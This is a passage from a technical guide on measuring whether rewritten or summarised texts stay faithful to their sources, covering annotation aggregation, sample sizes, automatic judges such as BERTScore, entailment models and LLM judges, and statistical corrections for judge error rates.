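| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

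The average score did better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but for only three of five on each of the other two datasets, where most of the gaps are well within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small gap doesn't rule out a problem with the annotators. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the average score led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from people who accepted any summary that was at least half right.

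The two clear results are weaker than they look. HaluEval has no human faithfulness labels. It treats existing news summaries as faithful and pairs them with false versions written by ChatGPT, so its result can't be used to judge how annotators behave. For most of AggreFact-Other, people labelled claims or marked individual errors, and these labels were later converted to one per text. Its texts also split badly into sentences. A researcher checked 61 of the resulting pieces and found that 54% were fragments or unclear. If a judge rejects one fragment, the strict score drops to 0, while the average falls only partway. For two of the Qwen models, even the most lenient rule, which accepts a text if any sentence is faithful, matched the labels better than the average did.

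The test also requires the judges' error rates to stay below a limit, which the researchers put at 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two datasets, any rate under 50% is acceptable. They estimated the rates by labelling the sentences of 25 summaries per dataset. All the estimates are below the limits, but the samples are small. The researchers state in the main text that the 95% confidence intervals are also below the limits, but in the appendix all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN and three for AggreFact-Other extend past them.

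The calculation of the limits also assumes that judges wrongly reject sentences as often as they wrongly accept them, but they were prompted to reject a sentence when in doubt. Extra rejections lower the strict score most. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of sentences would fail 34% of perfectly faithful eight-sentence summaries.

A manual review gives better evidence that "faithful" labels can hide errors. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had rejected at least one sentence. One of the researchers then compared sentences that all five had rejected with the source, in up to 25 of these summaries per dataset:

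| Dataset | Share of "faithful" summaries with a rejected sentence | Sentences reviewed | Confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 |

Of the 78 sentences, 61 were unfaithful. One summary put Barcelona six points clear in the league, when the source said the team's manager was six games from the title. Other confirmed errors were text left over from web pages, such as an invitation to click for more news. These are additions but would mislead nobody. The reviewer labelled only the rejected sentences and so knew that the judges had objected to them, which could have encouraged the reviewer to agree. Only 10 sentences came from DiverSumm, so the 50% there could easily have been 30% or 70%.

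The researchers then repeated the analysis within single sentences, using two datasets where people had labelled each sentence. A model split the sentences into about five claims each, and the average again beat the strict score in all ten comparisons. A manual check confirmed a real error in 9 of 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful but all five judges had faulted. Several of these errors would matter in meeting minutes. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, another reported unanimous support where the source had only "the ayes have it", and a third presented a recommendation as a settled plan.

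This shows that some labels miss local errors, but not why. An annotator may have noticed the wrong resolution number and forgiven it, or may not have noticed it. Asking for a separate label on every statement helps in both cases, but a stricter instruction would help only if the annotator had noticed the error.

### Combining the labels

With two annotators, the first step is to decide each statement's label. A majority vote discards errors that only one annotator noticed, and in the claim-rewriting study only one annotator reported the change in 23 of the 30 disputed or changed claims. If each annotator independently finds 70% of the errors, a majority vote of three would find 78%, while following up every error reported by either of two annotators would find 91%. In practice the gain is smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

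A third person should review every statement that either annotator marked as wrong, using both explanations and the source passages. This prevents a majority from outvoting a correct objection and removes false alarms. The original labels should be kept for calculating agreement, because agreement calculated after a discussion mostly reflects the discussion.

The second step is to combine statements into a result for the document. Dutta and colleagues average the scores across all turns of a podcast script, on a scale from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 5 (faithful). A 20-turn script with one invented turn scored 1 and 19 turns scored 5 would average 4.8. The average is useful for tracking how much of a system's output has support, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to publish the script.

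The strict rule finds the invented turn but needs confirmed labels, because if annotators wrongly reject 2% of statements, a faithful rewrite with 50 statements has a 64% chance of failing. Long documents also fail more often than short ones at the same error rate per statement. A good compromise is to report both the share of rewrites with at least one confirmed major error, which shows how often users would get an unreliable document, and the number of errors per 100 statements, which allows a fair comparison between long and short texts.

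### How many rewrites to check

Small samples can't separate two good systems. Suppose the true shares of rewrites with a major error are $p_1$ and $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rewrites from each system, if the two sets of sources are independent.

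| Error rates | Rewrites needed per system |
|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 59 |
| 20% and 10% | 197 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 6% and 4% | 1,861 |

Suppose annotators check 200 rewrites from each of two systems and find major errors in 20 from the first and 10 from the second. The difference is 0.05, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} = 0.05 \pm 0.051$$

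The second system made half as many errors, but the interval runs from −0.001 to 0.101, so the data are barely compatible with no difference.

Giving both systems the same 200 sources can make the comparison more precise, because difficult documents then affect both. If both systems failed on 6 sources, the first alone on 14 and the second alone on 4, a calculation that uses the pairing gives an interval for the difference in failure rates from 0.009 to 0.091, which excludes zero.

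The sample size that matters is the number of rewrites, even when annotators label individual statements. One mistake in interpreting a document may make ten statements wrong, so 2,000 statements from 20 documents are much weaker evidence than 2,000 from 400. If annotators find no errors in 100 rewrites, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling documents. They leave out differences between annotators, which spanned 28 percentage points in the claim-rewriting study. If the budget is limited, paying a second annotator to judge part of the sample may be more useful than paying the same person to judge another hundred rewrites.

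## Extending human labels with automatic judges

People can label a few hundred rewrites with care, but many systems produce thousands. An automatic judge can label the rest, and the human labels then show how often the judge is wrong.

ROUGE-L and its repairs failed on the committee example because they count matching words. The methods here try to compare meaning. The source was "The committee approved the plan on Monday. It will cost 40 million dollars." In principle, each method should treat the four rewrites as follows:

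| Method | A, reworded and faithful | B, decision reversed | C, cost omitted | D, reaction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | High score | High score | Lower recall | Lower precision |
| Entailment in both directions | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Checking the rewrite's claims against the source | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Language model with the human rubric | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

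### BERTScore compares word vectors

To compute BERTScore, a language model such as BERT first splits both texts into tokens and gives each token a vector that depends on the whole sentence. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Each source token then takes its closest match in the rewrite, and each rewrite token its closest match in the source. With vectors $\mathbf{x}_1 \dots \mathbf{x}_m$ for the source and $\mathbf{y}_1 \dots \mathbf{y}_n$ for the rewrite, all scaled to length 1,

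$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\, \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j$$

F1 combines precision and recall as usual. The matching is greedy, so each token is paired with its closest match even if another token already has the same match. Matches can be anywhere in the text, so A loses little for putting the cost first. The omission in C lowers recall, but less than it lowers ROUGE-L recall, because "dollars" still gets partial credit for its closest match.

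Raw scores bunch together near the top of the scale. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced BERTScore, averaged the scores of a million pairs of random sentences and used this average, $b$, as the new zero:

$$R_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{R-b}{1-b}$$

If $b$ is 0.83, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.71. The rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their order.

B still gets a high score. As with the older word vectors, opposites such as "approved" and "rejected" have similar vectors because they fit the same contexts, and the identical sentence around them makes their vectors even more similar. If their similarity is 0.9 and the other 12 words match perfectly, B scores 0.99.

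Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, measured this weakness on a related method. They trained a model to hide each word of a generated text and look for the closest match in the source, and flagged the word if the similarity was below 0.68. On answers and news summaries in which people had marked hallucinations, the method found 76% to 83% of unsupported text but only 16% to 18% of text that contradicted the source. In one example, a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws in the source but "urged" them in the summary. The model matched "urged" to "oppose" with a similarity of 0.787, slightly higher than the 0.782 for the correct match between "April" and "April".

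BERTScore also struggled with a set of French sentence pairs in which people had replaced words with synonyms or with similar-looking words. Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *-PLUIE*, searched for the cut-off that gave the best F1 for recognising paraphrases. That cut-off accepted every pair, for an accuracy of 33%. Rejecting every pair would have given 66%, so the low accuracy partly reflects the choice to maximise F1. But no cut-off gave a higher F1 than accepting every pair, and a version of BERTScore built on a newer model did no better.

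### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which researchers call neutral. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used such a model to check sentences that software had written from lists of facts. The same two checks work for a rewrite:

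1. To find hallucination, use the source as the premise and the rewrite as the hypothesis.
2. To find omission, use the rewrite as the premise and each source statement in turn as the hypothesis.

In one of their examples, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The text implies the location with a probability of 0.97 but implies that Blue Spice is a pub with a probability of only 0.04, so that fact is missing. In the other direction, the facts imply the text with a probability of only 0.11, because they don't mention children.

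The text omits the fact that Blue Spice is a pub but doesn't deny it. The model still gave contradiction a probability of 0.87, presumably because it associates pubs with adults. The method correctly flagged an error, but anyone who used the contradiction probability to tell distortions from omissions would have mislabelled this omission as a distortion.

The first check also catches claims that the rewrite has made stronger, and the second catches claims that it has made weaker.

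On restaurant descriptions from one text generator, the method agreed with expert labels for 97.8% of texts. On descriptions written by people, which varied more in wording, it chose the correct label out of four for only 60%. For example, it rejected "adult-only" as a way to say "family-friendly: no". Restructured text is closer to the human descriptions, so a faithful rewrite like A could fail if the model doesn't recognise that "passed" means "approved".

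### Splitting the text into claims

An entailment model that checks a whole document at once can miss one false sentence among many true ones. The usual remedy is to split the text into single claims and check each separately. A recent version is HallDetect, from *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026).

A language model first extracts the claims. Its instructions are to copy the wording exactly, because a model that paraphrases a false claim may silently correct it. The software then cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages of different lengths. An entailment model compares the claim $c$ with every passage $k$, and the claim's score is

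$$S(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

B's claim "The committee rejected the plan on Monday" should score close to −1. D's claim "Residents welcomed the decision" should score close to 0, because no passage supports or contradicts it. HallDetect combines the $n$ claims into a score for the whole text:

$$\text{hallucination score} = 1 - \sqrt[n]{S(c_1) \times \dots \times S(c_n)}$$

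If any claim scores 0 or less, the text gets the maximum score of 1. Oukelmoun and colleagues flag texts at a cut-off of 0.5.

This rule is much stricter with contradictions than with additions. Suppose D has three well-supported claims that score 0.95 each and an invented one that scores 0.01. Its hallucination score is 0.70, so it fails. If D instead has 49 supported claims and the same invented one, its score is only 0.13 and it passes. This longer version would have failed if the invented claim had scored −0.01. For long rewrites, reporting each claim's result is better than combining the results.

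Taking the strongest contradiction from any passage can also cause false alarms. If the minutes record that the committee rejected an earlier plan in March, that passage alone may seem to contradict the true claim that the committee approved the plan on Monday. Exact copying can leave a claim unclear, since someone who reads "It will cost 40 million dollars" alone can't tell what "it" refers to.

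In tests with small language models on consumer hardware, HallDetect beat comparable methods on three of four datasets. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't compare it with large commercial judges. Their datasets had no labels for individual claims, so its accuracy at locating errors is unknown. HallDetect can't detect C without a second pass that looks for the source's claims in the rewrite.

### A test with planted errors

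In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic scores fall steadily as a text gets worse. They took 100 correct answers to Google search questions and had a language model paraphrase each one, then change more and more of its facts in four steps. This gave 500 answers at five levels of error. Each scoring method compared these answers with the correct ones, so the study did not test faithfulness to a longer source.

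Six open language models acted as judges. An alternative method split both texts into claims, checked each text's claims against the other text and calculated an F1 score. The best possible correlation between score and level is −1. For Pearson's coefficient, this means the score falls in a straight line as the level rises, and for Kendall's tau, it means the score puts the levels in the right order.

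| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claims, checked by an entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claims, checked by the language model | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same language model. The other five judges had Pearson coefficients between −0.62 and −0.74.

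However, the design favours claim splitting, because the levels count how many facts have changed and a claim-based F1 measures almost the same thing. A judge that gave the lowest score whenever an important fact was wrong would correlate less well with the levels, but it might be the better judge for meeting minutes. The experiments also date from 2025 and used even older models, so they are weak evidence about current judges.

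Gharsallah and colleagues note another weakness that their test doesn't cover. Other researchers found that adding empty sentences, such as ones beginning "the document discusses", can raise the scores that specialised entailment models give. Restructured texts often open with such a sentence.

### A language model with the human rubric

A language model can also apply the human annotators' rubric. Its prompt contains the source, the rewrite, the definition of each label and a few worked examples. Like the annotators, the model must give every statement a label and a supporting passage, make one pass through each text, and not fact-check the source.

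Such a judge can in principle catch B, C and D, and it is the only one of the four methods that can apply a definition of severity. In practice, judges have missed serious damage in the DELEGATE-52 study and have rejected some correct answers in *The Illusion of Progress*.

The reasons a judge gives are poor evidence of how it reached its score. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tested three open models that listed the errors in a text, explained them, rated their severity and then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers edited the list and had the model score the text again. For news summaries judged on factual consistency, adding an error of the highest severity that supposedly ruined the whole text changed the score in only 24% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. In another test, removing all but one of the listed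 errors changed the score about a third of the time.

A judge that ignores a made-up error may be right, because it still has access to the text, but its score then doesn't follow from its list of errors. The safest solution is to count the labels instead of using an overall score. Terentowicz and colleagues note that one existing metric adds up its own penalties, though it agrees less well with people.

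### Reading the probability of "yes"

A judge doesn't have to write anything. ParaPLUIE, which Lemesle and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks a language model whether two sentences are paraphrases and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

A score above 0 means yes. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.05, the score is 2.9. Calculating the score takes about as much computing as generating one token.

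The 2026 extension changes the question to suit the task. On pairs of revised scientific paragraphs, the method agreed with human preferences 61% of the time with both models tested, compared with 53% and 59% for judges that wrote out their choice, and it was up to 7.9 times faster. On the French sentence pairs where BERTScore did poorly, its accuracy was 70% to 75%, depending on the model and prompt. That is much better than 33%, but not far above the 66% for rejecting every pair, and the method recognised only about half to two thirds of the true paraphrases.

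Asking an automatic judge whether two texts mean the same thing should catch the errors in B, C and D, but a single score can't show which kind of error each contains. For restructured text, it makes more sense to ask whether the source supports each statement. The judge can then score the statements, and people can check those with scores closest to 0.

### Agreement among judges is not agreement with people

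*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* used three runs of one judge model to check more than 24,000 statements for distortions, and found only 46 by majority vote. The runs agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.87, but the study reports no human labels for this task, so it can't show how many distortions the model missed.

Running the same judge several times reduces its random mistakes but not the ones it makes every time. Suppose 1,000 statements include 50 distortions, and a judge always catches the 20 obvious ones and always misses the 30 subtle ones. Three runs will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but a majority vote will still miss 60% of the distortions. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and in *Averaging Bias* all five judges sometimes wrongly rejected the same sentence.

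*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* compares judges with a person on a different task, choosing the more useful of two responses. On 30 pairs, the person agreed with the three judge runs at a kappa of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.67. The runs agreed with one another at 0.57 to 0.66 on the full set of 100. The person therefore agreed with the runs nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but one person's choices on 30 pairs can't establish how well the judge would detect distortions.

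### Correcting the judge's count

If a judge flags 12% of sentences, the true error rate could be higher or lower, because the judge misses some errors and flags some sound sentences. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The procedure is:

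1. Draw a random sample of the rewrites and have people label every sentence without seeing the judge's labels.
2. Run the judge on the same sentences, using a prompt that was final before anyone looked at this sample.
3. Calculate the hit rate $h$, the share of true errors that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of sound sentences that it flags.
4. Run the judge on all the rewrites and correct the share it flags, $p$.

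If the true error rate is $\theta$, the judge flags

$$p = \theta h + (1-\theta) f \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{h-f}$$

Suppose the judge flags 12% of sentences, catches 80% of true errors and clears 95% of sound sentences. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, and the corrected error rate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} = 0.093$$

Omissions need a separate calculation, based on source statements instead of rewrite sentences, because a judge may detect omissions more or less reliably than it detects errors in the rewrite's sentences.

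The corrected rate is less certain than the judge's raw count suggests, because $h$ and $f$ come from a small sample. If the judge labels $n$ sentences and the human sample contains $m_1$ errors and $m_0$ sound sentences, the approximate variance is

$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \frac{1}{(h-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 h(1-h)}{m_1}\right]$$

It is worth comparing this with the simplest alternative, which is to use the human labels alone. Take 10,000 sentences for the judge and 500 for people, of which 47 contain errors. The 95% margins are:

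| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.5 |
| Corrected judge that clears 95% of sound sentences | ±2.9 |
| Corrected judge that clears 98% of sound sentences | ±2.2 |

In the worked example, the judge makes the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot responses, where an estimate from human labels alone would have been more precise than one using any of the seven judges they tested. A judge helped on an easier benchmark.

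A newer method called PPI++ starts from the human error rate and uses the judge only to adjust it. If people find errors in a share $e$ of the sample and the judge flags a share $p_s$ of the same sentences, the estimate is

$$\theta = e + \lambda\,(p - p_s)$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the quality of the judge. For a useless judge it falls towards 0, which leaves the human rate unchanged. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.6. If people find errors in 10% of the sample, and the judge flags 13% of the sample but 12% of all sentences, the estimate is 9.4%. The margin is about ±1.9 points, narrower than with the human labels or the corrected judge alone.

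All these margins are calculated as if sentences were independent, so the real ones are wider. Repeatedly resampling whole rewrites and recalculating the result gives a more accurate interval.

### When the correction breaks down

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. If the true error rate is 1%, the judge in the example flags 5.75% of sentences, and most of those are false alarms. The false-alarm rate estimated from a sample of 500 sentences can easily be off by a percentage point. If the estimate is 4% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate is 2.3%, more than double the true rate. If it is 6%, the corrected rate is below zero. The estimated hit rate would be even less reliable, since the sample would contain only about five errors.

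A weak judge causes a similar problem because the formula divides by $h-f$. If this difference is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate moves the result by almost five points.

The correction can also fail when someone reuses old human labels for a new rewriting model. Suppose the judge caught 80% of the old model's errors, which were mostly obvious additions, but catches only 40% of the new model's, which are subtle distortions. If both models have a true error rate of 9.3%, the judge flags 8.3% of the new model's sentences, and the old correction gives an estimated error rate of 4.4%, about half the true rate.

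Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with exam questions. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points.

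Fiedler recommends calculating $h-f$ separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ. This check can still miss a bad correction, as it did on mathematics questions. The values there were similar enough to pass, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points when the two models were practically tied.

A new domain can change both of the judge's rates. A judge tested on council minutes may raise more false alarms on radiology reports because it doesn't recognise the abbreviations. If the share of faulty sentences changes but the judge's rates don't, the Rogan–Gladen formula still works with old labels, whereas PPI++ becomes biased. But an evaluator can't know that the rates are the same without labelling some of the new texts, and once those labels exist, PPI++ is usually the better choice.

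The human labels may be wrong too. When Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 cases where their entailment method disagreed with crowd workers' ratings, they decided the method was right in 42. If annotators miss real errors, a judge that catches them appears to raise false alarms, and the correction then removes those errors from the count. Researchers should therefore review the disagreements before calculating the rates.

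Even a good correction fixes only the estimated number of errors and doesn't identify which sentences the judge got wrong. In the worked example, 10,000 sentences contain about 930 errors. The judge misses about 190 of them and wrongly flags about 450 faithful sentences. Anyone who needs to rely on a particular set of minutes still has to compare it with the source.
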